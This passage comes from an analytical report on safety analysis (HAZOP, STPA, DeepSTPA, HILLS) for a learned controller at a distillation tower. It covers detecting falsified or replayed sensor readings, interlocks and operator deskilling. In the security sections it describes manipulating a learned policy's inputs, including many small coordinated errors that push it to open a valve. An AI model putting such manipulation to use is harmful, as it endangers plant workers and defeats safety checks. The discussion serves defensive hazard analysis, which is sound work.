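A low detection rate can also raise suspicion. An hour contains 120 readings at this rate, so a detector that flags 6% of them would raise about seven alarms, compared with an average of 0.12 false alarms in a normal hour. The zero detection rates for replayed readings are more worrying, though the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The loop almost always ran steadily, so readings replayed from an earlier hour were probably close to the true values. A real intruder would replay readings to hide a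 change, and any sensor left out of the replay might then show that change. *A robust hybrid framework combining deductive temporal logic* reports a detector that found 78% of replay attacks on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, with 64% of its replay alarms correct.

Simple limit alarms missed most of the falsifications. The median share of readings they flagged was zero at the three milder severity levels and 11% at the most severe.

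Blakely edited recorded data, so no controller reacted to the false readings, and none of his falsifications adapted to the detectors. The two processes also differ in ways besides one being real and the other simulated. His results do not show how a learned controller would behave under attack, but they are a good reason not to apply detection rates from a simulator to a plant. Likewise, the drop from 0.89 to 0.60 in the attack results demonstrates a weakness in one network, and the drop could be smaller or larger in a plant with noisier sensors or different equipment.

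### What a separate interlock still prevents

Suppose the tower's target level is 50% and an interlock with its own sensor shuts the tower down at 70%. An intruder makes the controller's reading 12 points too low. If the controller brings the reading back to its target, the true level settles at about 62% while the screen shows 50%, and the interlock does not act. If the intruder increases the error to 25 points, the true level rises towards 75% and the interlock stops the tower at 70%.

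This protection depends on the intruder being unable to reach the interlock's sensor, logic or trip setting. Koelemij (2026) argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that an AI system should have no authority to change trip settings or bypass safeguards. Otherwise, someone who gained control of the AI could use that authority.

The interlock does not prevent several kinds of harm that can occur while the level is below 70%. The tower may separate the butadiene poorly and make off-specification product, or it may waste steam for weeks. Butadiene also forms solid polymer faster when it is hotter, so a falsified temperature reading could lead to slow fouling of the reboiler without any limit being crossed. Koelemij points out that a series of small moves, each plausible by itself, can use up a plant's safety margin. If a sudden disturbance raised the level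 by one point a minute, operators would have 8 minutes to respond before a trip if the level started at 62%, compared with 20 minutes if it started at 50%.

An intruder could also cause harm by triggering the interlock unnecessarily. Each unnecessary trip interrupts production and forces another start-up, a condition for which a learned controller may have little training data. Checks that do not use the network can help detect manipulation. A laboratory sample can reveal off-specification product, and a gauge mounted on the vessel can reveal a false level reading.

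### Security in HAZOP and STPA

A cyber HAZOP extends the ordinary study to deliberate digital causes. For the tower's high-level row, the team would ask whether someone could use the network to make the controller close the waste-heat valve, and whether the same access would disable the valve limit, the alarm or the interlock. If one intruder could defeat three of the four safeguards, the team can no longer count all four as independent.

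Chemical Processing suggests that existing HAZOP and layer of protection studies also cover causes such as lost visibility, late signals and unauthorised changes to control parameters. Its list does not include a learned model's response to false but plausible readings.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* does examine a model's inputs. It applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the model's development, and the model's internal workings. It adds "attack" as a deviation and lists threats under it, including evasion, the usual term for altering a trained model's inputs. Its worked example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. A plant team could borrow the entry, but would have to work out which false readings matter for a distillation tower.

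STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed, applies STPA to security. Analysts still start from losses and unsafe control actions, then ask how an adversary could bring them about. A later variant, STPA-SafeSec, treats a compromised sensor or controller as one more way for a control action to become unsafe, as Blakely explains. He derived his falsifications from an analysis of this kind on the sodium facility, but used them to test detectors, not a learned controller. For the tower, an analyst could write this scenario:

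The scenario covers one plainly false input. It would not lead the analyst to a case in which 20 readings are each wrong by less than their calibration tolerance but together make the policy open the valve. STPA allows the analyst to add that case as a second scenario, but engineers would still have to search the trained policy by computer to find the dangerous combination, and repeat the search whenever they retrain the policy.

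## Loss of operator skill

Plants usually rely on an operator to take over when false readings or other problems make a controller perform badly. This safeguard becomes less dependable as operators lose the ability to hold the tower's liquid level steady by hand.

Operators can also make the same mistakes at the valves because they trust a wrong output (over-reliance) or don't know the plant's current state (loss of situation awareness).

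| Problem | Example at the tower | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The operator sees an odd valve position and accepts it because the AI is usually right | Show a wrong valve setting in a simulator and see whether the operator objects |
| Loss of situation awareness | The operator takes over without knowing that the level has been falling for 20 minutes | Stop the operator in mid-shift and ask what the tower is doing |
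| Deskilling | The operator knows that the level is low, but moves the valve too far and sets the level swinging | Brief the operator fully, then have them run the tower by hand |

The problems can be linked. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on AI in colonoscopy, describes over-reliance as a possible cause of gradual skill loss. But the problems need different remedies, because an operator can learn what the tower is doing from a good briefing but cannot regain a sense of how far to turn a valve that way.

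### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of deskilling is by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about the process plants and aircraft of her day, so her argument does not depend on machine learning. It has three premises:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator is left to watch the automation and to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.
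2. Skills fade without use. Manual control loses its fine judgement of how far and when to move a valve. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall, and people build up that knowledge only by acting and seeing the result.
3. Takeovers tend to be harder than ordinary running. Something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs unusual actions and more skill than average.

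Automation removes the practice operators need for their remaining work. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

The premise that skills fade without practice most needs evidence. Bainbridge cites studies, collected by Edwards and Lees in 1974, of process operators moving a plant to a new output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new value, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. These studies show that practice matters, but because they compare different people, they do not show how quickly an experienced operator who stops practising begins to perform like a novice.

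Some takeovers are easy, such as a planned switch to manual control on a calm day, but automation can make others harder by hiding a growing fault. If deposits slowly foul the tower's reboiler, the controller can open the waste-heat valve a little further each week and keep the level on target. The operator may see nothing wrong until the valve is fully open, and then takes over a tower with no spare heating capacity.

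### Manual takeover after four years

Before the learned controller, operators at Yokkaichi adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times in a year of continuous running. They no longer make these adjustments, which would total about 140,000 over four years.

Most of these adjustments were probably small and taught the operators little. But if just one in a hundred dealt with a real upset, the operators have lost about 350 chances a year to practise handling one. They got this practice because conventional control has weaknesses that the learned controller does not share.

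The illustrative HAZOP row for a high level lists "operator can switch the AI off" as a safeguard. Operators are unlikely to forget how to do that, but noticing the problem in time and then running the tower by hand are harder. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can help operators notice the problem, but it does not help them run the tower by hand.

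Four years without problems related to the model is good evidence about the controller but not about the operators' manual skill, which they may have had few occasions to use in that time. The plant would have to test the operators to find out whether they can still take over.

The plant may already have a baseline for such a test. If its data historian kept the records from before 2022, they show how operators moved the valves and how the level responded, although compression may have removed some smaller swings. Engineers could ask each operator to run the tower by hand for a few hours in similar weather, then compare the number of valve movements, the size of the swings and the settling time with those in the old records. An announced session after a briefing would mainly test skill, while an unannounced one would also test whether the operator knew what the tower was doing.

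A plant would need many tests to support a specific failure probability. Wen's typical failure probability for an operator's response to an alarm is 0.1. If ten test takeovers all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because a team that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Supporting a figure of 0.1 would take 29 consecutive successes. Even that result would be an average over the people tested, and a veteran of manual control may do far better than someone hired last year.

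### Why deskilling is hard to record

A HAZOP team can compare the liquid level with an intended value, but operators' skill normally has no intended value and no clear point at which it departs from what the designer wanted. Operators are as capable the day after the AI starts as they were the day before, so a team that counts manual takeover as a safeguard at approval may be right at the time.

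A workforce can also lose a skill through turnover, even if no individual operator loses it. Suppose twenty operators run a tower, and each year the two most experienced retire and two newcomers replace them. After four years, eight of the twenty have never run the tower by hand as part of their normal work. After ten years, this is true of all twenty. Bainbridge reported a similar concern in 1983, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

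Deskilling affects the process indirectly, by weakening every safeguard in the analysis that relies on manual takeover, such as the Korean requirement for a working switch to manual operation.

Layer of protection analysis treats the controller and the operator as independent safeguards, but a more reliable controller gives the operator less practice. Suppose operators have to take over from a controller ten times a year and mishandle one takeover in ten, so the plant has one mishandled takeover a year. With a better controller, they have to take over only once a year, but they are out of practice and mishandle half of their takeovers, which means one mishandled takeover every two years. The plant is safer than before, but an analyst who still assumed that operators mishandle one takeover in ten would have predicted one mishandled takeover every ten years.

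Analysts can still write the hazard down, for example as an STPA entry:

> UCA-3: The operators [source] provide too late [type] a command to close the waste-heat valve partway [command] when the learned controller is off and the level is falling towards its lower design limit [context]. [H-1]

A loss scenario could then explain the delay. For instance, the operator last ran the tower by hand three years ago, so he makes a small adjustment and waits to see its effect before making a larger one. Bainbridge describes how an operator who is out of practice has to wait for feedback and may not be able to tell a fault in the plant from his own misjudged action.

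Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task, is another option. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden nuclear research project, Bye (2026) expects most modern versions of these methods to remain usable with AI because they start from the person's role rather than the technology. But he also asks, without offering data, whether analysts can still assume that people can intervene after a long period of only monitoring.

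### Evidence from control rooms

Experiments with AI in control rooms have mostly tested how people perform while they have its help. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 participants run a simulated formaldehyde plant (though the reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48). Both groups had on-screen procedures, and one also had an AI system that suggested actions and, where needed, exact control settings.

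Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. The group with AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the procedures more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But it scored lower on situation awareness, although the abstract lists greater awareness as a benefit. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

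The published paper reports better overall performance with AI, but the preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, reports better performance without it, so that measure is best set aside. The remaining results suggest that AI help can make people quicker but less aware of the plant's state. They do not show deskilling, because nobody tested the AI group again without the AI. Participants also rated their familiarity with control rooms at only 2 out of 5 on average, so many of them probably had little skill to lose.

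An older experiment has the same limitation. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify abnormal operating procedures in a nuclear plant. The system cut errors and decision time by 25% each. This result shows that the system helped, but not how well the students could have performed without it after a year of use.

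The closest match to Yokkaichi in length of exposure comes from accounting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accounting is very different from controlling a distillation tower, but this is at least a case of experienced workers losing a skill over years.

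### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have measured unaided performance more directly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

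The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

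A change in the patients is a more plausible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences may remain. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier unaided rate, as would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

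Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Three months seems a very short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the system.

Attention and effort can change faster than skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) reported randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. They are unlikely to have forgotten arithmetic in that time, so the decline was probably in attention or effort.

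Other studies of colonoscopy found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
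|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But the study could have missed a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

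*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a Japanese hospital over three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI continued to improve. However, a reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The reply suggests this may be because AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

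A plant could make the same mistake if it measured only routine performance. An operator's average error in controlling level may stay the same under steady conditions while his ability to recover from a sudden loss of heat gets worse.

None of these medical results transfers easily to the tower. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept doing some examinations without AI, and the Norwegian doctors used it for months rather than years. An operator at Yokkaichi may have gone four years without regular manual control. Medical studies that found no loss of skill are therefore only mildly reassuring, and the Polish result may not involve a loss of skill at all. The Norwegian study's design is more useful to a plant than its result, because it measures the same people before, during and after automation.

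### Keeping or replacing the skill

Simulator training is the obvious remedy, and it suits the tower. Bainbridge says a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Operators who used to adjust two valves every 15 minutes probably don't need fast reactions. Yokogawa's engineers have already built a simulated tower to train the controller.

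If operators trained on the same simulator as the controller, they would learn the same errors and could not be relied on to correct them when they take over. A simulator also cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as fixed responses.

Scheduling time for operators to run the tower manually avoids the simulator's errors. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift. One hour in every 12-hour shift would give the tower's operators 2,920 adjustments a year, a twelfth of the old number. It would also add manually controlled data to the archive, which could help engineers retrain the controller. The plant would lose some of its steam savings during those hours, and an operator's mistake would affect a real column of butadiene. Managers would probably schedule practice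 on calm days, when operators have the least to learn.

Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that language models could give operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to force them to stay active. Bainbridge warned against something similar in 1983, arguing that operators will stop trusting a computer if designers deliberately make it fail more often. Deliberate errors would be safer in a simulator, where operators know to expect them.

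Another reply is that operators gain other skills. During the Yokkaichi trial they saw the AI use the valves in ways they had not thought of, and some may have learned from it. The Japanese doctors who improved are also evidence that AI need not make people worse. But seeing a good answer is not always enough to learn from it. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with AI. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. Operators may likewise get better at supervising the controller without learning to run the process themselves when it is off.

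A plant can also use automatic shutdown instead of relying on manual takeover. Bainbridge considers this the straightforward solution where stopping the process is simple and cheap. If the AI failed, the tower would then come to a controlled stop instead of being run manually for hours. The plant could remove manual takeover from the safeguards listed in its hazard analysis. But someone would still have to restart the tower, and if operators do that by hand, they would be performing one of the hardest manual tasks with very little recent practice.

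## The case that the methods' boundaries cause the omissions

One explanation for the gaps is that the methods themselves steer analysts towards the running plant. The argument goes as follows:

1. Analysts find hazards by asking a set of questions about a diagram, so the diagram and the questions influence what they find.
2. HAZOP teams start from drawings of the plant, and STPA analysts usually start from the control loops of the system in operation.
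3. The five hazards arise during development, over time or in people's abilities, which those diagrams do not show.
4. The methods therefore do not prompt analysts to consider the five hazards, and most analysts leave them out.

The third premise is too broad. Input manipulation happens while the plant is running, and the falsified readings appear to come from sensors in the control loop. Sensor drift takes time, but it also affects part of that loop. The premise fits training-data faults, retraining and deskilling better.

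The conclusion could also mean either that a method forbids an entry, so analysts who follow it correctly cannot record the hazard, or that it merely does not prompt for the entry, so they can still record the hazard if they happen to think of it. STPA does not forbid entries on retraining or deskilling, because UCA-2 (engineers install a policy that is worse at start-up) and UCA-3 (operators close the valve too late) both follow its ordinary format. The argument therefore has to be that STPA does not prompt analysts for these entries.

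### Where STPA analysts may draw the boundary

Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system's boundaries can be drawn "anywhere the person defining the system wants". She and the STPA handbook both recommend including whatever the designers have some control over, which for a conventional controller is mostly the equipment, the control program and the operating procedures. The designers of a learned controller also choose its simulator, reward and training records, so this advice would bring the training-data pipeline inside the boundary. The advice helps less when a plant buys a finished controller, because the plant's engineers may have had no say in the training.

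Leveson's example of a chemical plant shows how a boundary can exclude a slow change. A company builds a plant far from any town, and over the years people move closer to it for work or cheap land. The designers usually cannot prevent this, so Leveson finds it most convenient to draw the boundary around the plant and define the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals. That hazard stays the same while the number of people it could injure grows. But she also writes that analysts should consider the larger system, including the zoning laws that control building near the plant. An analyst with little time would probably still draw the boundary around the plant.

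*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learned parts, also describes the method as broad. It notes that STPA encourages analysts to include non-technical controllers such as training, human oversight and government regulation.

The second premise is true of how analysts usually use STPA, but not of the method itself. Leveson and Thomas give an example control structure for a whole industry, with the organisations that develop a system on one side and those that operate it on the other. They write that analysts usually apply STPA first to the operating process, which is a single box on the operations side. An analyst who stops there leaves out development. This seems to be common, since only two of the 31 analyses in the survey by Qi and colleagues modelled development.

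### The questions in the STPA handbook

Leveson and Thomas list causes to consider when writing loss scenarios, and give further advice elsewhere in the handbook. Much of it bears on the five hazards:

| Hazard | Related advice from Leveson and Thomas |
|---|---|
| Training-data faults | Consider whether the control algorithm is flawed, and whether an adversary introduced the flaw |
| Retraining | Consider whether the algorithm has become inadequate through change; consider software updates made from outside; analyse every planned change |
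| Sensor drift | Consider whether the sensor has degraded or changed over time |
| Input manipulation | Consider whether an adversary could inject, spoof or tamper with the feedback |
| Deskilling | Consider how training and past experience affect an operator's decisions; consider complacency and over-reliance |

The advice applies most directly to sensor drift and input manipulation. An analyst who went through every listed question for the tower's level transmitter would have to ask whether it had degraded and, if the analysis covered security, whether someone could falsify its signal.

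Retraining is nearly as well covered. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft software that a manufacturer can update over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. They also write that "planned changes must always be subjected to a hazard analysis."

Identifying hazards from training data depends more on the analyst. A policy trained on an archive with no plant start-ups has a flawed control algorithm, but asking whether the algorithm is flawed does not prompt the analyst to check the archive. Similarly, an analyst who asks about an operator's past experience will identify deskilling only by also asking how recent that experience is.

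Some of this advice is also easy to miss because the points about outside updates and over-reliance are in an appendix. Leveson and Thomas call the appendix almost surely incomplete and say analysts should not use it as a checklist.

These differences allow a rough test of whether analysts omit hazards because the method does not prompt for them. If they do, they should cover sensor drift and input manipulation better than training data. But the two STPA studies of nuclear plants, by Kwon and colleagues and by Mascherona and colleagues, both name faults in training data, and neither covers drift or manipulation.

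The results printed in the two papers suggest that people writing about AI think first of its training data, regardless of which questions the method includes. This evidence is inconclusive, because both papers are short and print only part of their results, and either team may have worked from a briefer account of STPA than the handbook.

An ordinary STPA can identify some of these hazards. Leveson and Thomas describe an STPA from Nathaniel Peper's master's thesis, set in an aircraft factory that was introducing robots. Workers there use handheld controls to drive large motorised vehicles that carry aircraft parts, and safety scanners are meant to stop a vehicle when something is in its way. A team of eight asked how a driver could hit an object. Their answers included scanners that had degraded over time and changes to the vehicle's controller that the driver did not know about. The team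 also discussed having the drive motors detect resistance, so that a vehicle would stop after hitting something the scanners had missed.

That analysis took three weeks and about 300 hours. Analysts with only a day or two may run out of time before they ask about an ageing scanner. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* cites earlier research in which STPA looked useful but took too long for rapid software development and required expertise that developers often lacked.

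The handbook also has a procedure for unplanned changes. Analysts write down the assumptions a system's safety depends on, and someone checks during operation that they still hold. One of the handbook's examples is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. TCAS was specified on the assumption that air traffic would stay below a stated density for 20 years.

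The procedure also covers assumptions about people. TCAS is safe only if airlines train their pilots to follow it when it conflicts with the ground controller. After two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, it emerged that one airline had not been giving its pilots this training for a long time, and apparently nobody had been checking.

For the tower, an analyst could record the assumption that every operator on shift can hold the liquid level by hand, and require the plant to test that assumption once a year. This would cover deskilling without changing STPA.

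### HAZOP and the piping diagram

The argument from prompts is stronger for HAZOP, because the team works through the piping and instrumentation diagram, which does not show a simulator, a rule for cleaning data or an operator's skill.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* explains that HAZOP also assumes a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent. If the specification sets no separate error limit for start-up, the team has no deviation to find when a retrained policy performs worse only at start-up.

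Repeating the study does not solve this. By the time a team revises the tower's study, engineers may have retrained the policy and some experienced operators may have retired. Neither change alters the piping diagram, so a team that works through the same diagram with the same guide words has no more reason to ask about either change than the first team had.

Still, HAZOP does not forbid a team from using another diagram, and the New South Wales guideline itself calls for a separate study of electronic control systems. If the team drew the steps that turn plant records into training data, the ordinary guide words would work on them:

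| Column in the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section | Cleaning of the archive before training |
| Quantity | Number of start-up records |
| Guide word | LESS |
| Deviation | Fewer start-up records than the plant produced |
| Cause | A rule deletes every reading more than three standard deviations from the mean |
| Consequence | The policy does not learn how to control a cold column |
| Safeguards | None |
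| Action | Count the start-up records before and after cleaning |

### Three methods with wider boundaries

If narrow boundaries cause the omissions, analysts who use a method with wider boundaries should find more of the missing hazards. Researchers have extended both STPA and HAZOP, and three of the extended methods allow a rough test of this prediction. Their published examples are a car, an underwater vehicle and a drone, not process plants.

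#### DeepSTPA

DeepSTPA, the extension Qi and colleagues published with their survey, adds control loops for the model's development and treats the developers as controllers too. Their commands include designing the reward and choosing the training settings, and the diagram shows how the results pass through training and evaluation to the vehicle. DeepSTPA also divides the learned controller's box into the layers of its neural network.

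Qi and colleagues applied the method to an automatic emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. One unsafe control action they found is that a developer designs an incomplete reward function, for instance by forgetting a secondary goal, so the trained system sends the wrong signal to the brakes. They write that the original STPA cannot identify such an action without control loops for development. This is true of diagrams without those loops, but the handbook's example structure already has a development side, and UCA-2 needed only one more box.

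Another entry concerns errors in the network's estimate of the best action's value. These errors could also lead a policy trained on plant records to choose an untried valve movement. The suggested remedies include more varied training data.

#### HILLS

HILLS, the three-level HAZOP from *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, gives some old guide words new meanings at the level that covers the model's development. LESS, which at a chemical plant might mean too little water, now also means too little data. HILLS also adds new guide words at this level, such as INCAPABLE for data that nobody can label.

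In the underwater-vehicle example, people mislabel some training images, which makes the model's predictions less accurate, and the suggested safeguards include checking the labels. Another entry covers incomplete data cleaning that leaves values outside their proper range.

The vehicle's workflow diagram does not include labelling. The researchers added labelling to their list of things to examine and then found a fault in it. This supports the first premise, that what analysts put on the diagram affects what they find.

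#### RL-STPA

*RL-STPA* relies on experiments for much of the analysis that ordinary STPA bases on the control structure. Analysts cannot easily trace a neural network's reasons for a decision, so they divide the task into phases and test the trained policy in each phase under increasingly difficult conditions.

The researchers trained a simulated delivery drone, which then got past a tree safely on every test flight in still air, on 95% of flights in a wind of 4.5 m/s, on 55% at 9 m/s and on 40% at 18 m/s. They concluded that the training had included too little disturbance of this kind, and added training stages with wind. A plant could similarly test a policy by simulating colder feeds or a fouled reboiler.

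The researchers judged the drone safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, which seems optimistic. It failed on about one flight in 20 at that speed, and even in still air it sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m minimum. Even after 20 flights without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

After retraining, analysts using RL-STPA return to the separate phases and test the new policy. This could catch an update that improves performance in one phase but worsens it in another. But the cycle ends once they judge the policy fit for deployment, so it does not cover retraining during service.

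#### Grades for the three methods

This table grades only the published papers, using the same four grades as before. DeepSTPA and HILLS have further results online, so a hazard marked "absent" may appear in those results.

| Method | Training-data faults | Retraining | Sensor drift | Input manipulation | Deskilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTPA | Analysed | Absent (appears as a normal stage in a model's life) | Absent | Named (the label "perturbed") | Absent |
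| HILLS | Analysed | Absent | Absent (nearest: corrupted sensor data) | Analysed | Absent |
| RL-STPA | Analysed, for coverage only | Absent (appears as a remedy) | Absent (nearest: sensor noise and delay) | Absent | Absent |

The grade of "named" for DeepSTPA is generous because the paper labels one kind of unsafe control action "perturbed" without explaining the term. HILLS, however, uses the same word to mean that an outside attacker has altered the data.

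All three methods cover training data, but none covers retraining in service, sensor drift or deskilling. The omissions of retraining and deskilling fit the argument from boundaries fairly well. The new diagrams have places for collecting data and training a model, but not for an operator's loss of practice. HILLS considers human error, but in the development steps this means mistakes by the people who build the model.

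Sensor drift fits this explanation less well. DeepSTPA keeps all the ordinary steps of STPA, which include asking whether a sensor has degraded, yet the paper has no entry on drift. Qi and colleagues may have left it out for lack of space, since they had good reason to print the new findings and ordinary STPA could already have produced an entry on drift.

### Other explanations for the improvement

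The wider diagrams may not have caused the better coverage of training data. Researchers who design a method to find faults in training are already looking for them, and might have found them with an ordinary diagram. The three methods are also not fully independent evidence, since three of the five HILLS researchers worked on DeepSTPA.

Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA directly with ordinary STPA. They rate ordinary STPA as identifying hazards and their causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively". But they were rating their own method, and they give no count of hazards to support either rating.

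Their example of ordinary STPA was an analysis by another team, Sun, Li and Zio, of a different braking system. The comparison therefore changes the method, the analysts and the system at once, and any of the three could account for the difference. For instance, if Sun, Li and Zio's system had no reward function, no method could have found an incomplete one in it.

Qi and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because a diagram with more control actions leads to more unsafe control actions. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison gives little evidence about whether ordinary STPA would have missed the important unsafe control actions. They rate DeepSTPA as high in time and difficulty and ordinary STPA as low in both, so some of the improvement may come from the extra hours.

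A newer method has a similar weakness. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extend STPA to five stages in the life of a self-driving system for motorways, from gathering information to deployment. They find that an incomplete set of simulated road scenes can bias the training data. They write that an analyst who looked only at the system in operation would have missed most of the unsafe control actions they list.

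This is a plausible judgement about what another analysis would have missed, but it does not come from carrying one out. Kou and colleagues also list ordinary STPA as applicable in the later phases of development, whereas Leveson and Thomas recommend starting it at the concept stage.

A fairer test would give several teams the same learned controller, the same documents and the same number of hours. Half the teams, chosen at random, would use ordinary STPA, and the other half would use a version with control loops for training, retraining, sensor calibration and operators' practice. Outside reviewers would look for the five hazards in each team's records.

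Such a trial would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, if each of 20 teams needed the 300 hours spent at the aircraft factory. The result might still be inconclusive. Suppose five of the ten teams with the wider diagram found retraining, and only one of the other ten did. If the method made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

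A smaller test would need only teams that use ordinary STPA. After each team finished, the organisers would ask it one question about each of the five hazards and count the entries it added. Better prompts would probably help teams that had not thought of the hazards, but would make little difference to teams that had deliberately left them out.

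## The case that analysts' choices cause the omissions

Another explanation for the gaps is that analysts choose what to leave out. HAZOP and STPA both let the analyst set the system boundary. Some analysts include a hazard that others using the same method omit. On this view, the difference must come from the analysts, since the method is the same.

Comparing analyses can show that analysts' choices cause the omissions only if nothing else differs between the analyses. A team that omits training data may have studied a controller with no learned part, or the vendor may have refused to share the data. The best evidence would come from several teams examining the same system with the same method and documents. Few studies come close to that, and the ones described below are not about learned controllers.

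### STPA applied to development

*From Silos to Systems* is good evidence that STPA allows a wide boundary. The researchers applied the handbook's four steps to three AI systems: a linear-regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps needed only a few adaptations, and the researchers published the adapted procedure as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

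The analysts drew three boundaries for each system, each with its own control diagram. A boundary encloses the finished system in use, the development of the model, or the collection and processing of data. In the diagram for the sepsis data, all the controllers are people or teams. One unsafe control action is the data team choosing input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model is supposed to warn before anyone suspects sepsis, so with those inputs it could score well on past records and still be useless on the ward.

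However, the researchers did not draw the same boundaries for every system. They describe a data-collection boundary for the sepsis model and the image generators, but not for the insulin program, which most resembles a process controller. Perhaps that program learned in a simulator and had no archive to examine.

Access to information also varied. For the sepsis model, the lead researcher had one preliminary meeting with its developer and relied mainly on a published article. For the insulin program, she met two researchers every month, and for the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

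The researchers acknowledge that analysts' values and perspectives affect the result. Their own expertise includes responsible AI, and they set out to study development, so their work is better evidence of what STPA permits than of what a typical analyst would do. Even with these wide boundaries, the paper has no entry on sensor drift or on doctors losing the ability to recognise sepsis unaided.

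### From a Finnish ferry to a Korean reactor

Analysts' choices are easier to examine in the Korean analysis of reactor start-up because one of its sources is public. That source, *Hazard Analysis Process for Autonomous Vessels* (Valdez Banda and Kannos, 2019), applies an STPA-based process to two planned driverless ferries in Turku, Finland. One would cross a river about 100 metres wide, and the other would travel about 8 km to an island. The paper's list of hazards includes "AI software failure", which Kwon and colleagues later examined in depth.

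Kwon and colleagues cite the ferry report as a source for their table. Twelve of their unsafe control actions match entries in the report, 11 of them almost word for word. One ends with the stray words "potential causes", which is a sub-heading in the report. Their main additions concern training data and the switch to manual operation.

The two documents differ on several points that matter for the five hazards:

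| Subject | Ferry report | Korean table |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the system | Change management does not work properly | Configuration management does not work properly |
| Software updates | An update makes the system behave inappropriately | No entry |
| Errors in training data | Listed as a cause, with no safeguard of its own | Has an entry and a requirement |
| Damaged or manipulated data | Covered by a safeguard under a separate hazard, sensor error | No entry |
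| Switch to manual operation | No entry under AI software failure | Has an entry and a requirement |

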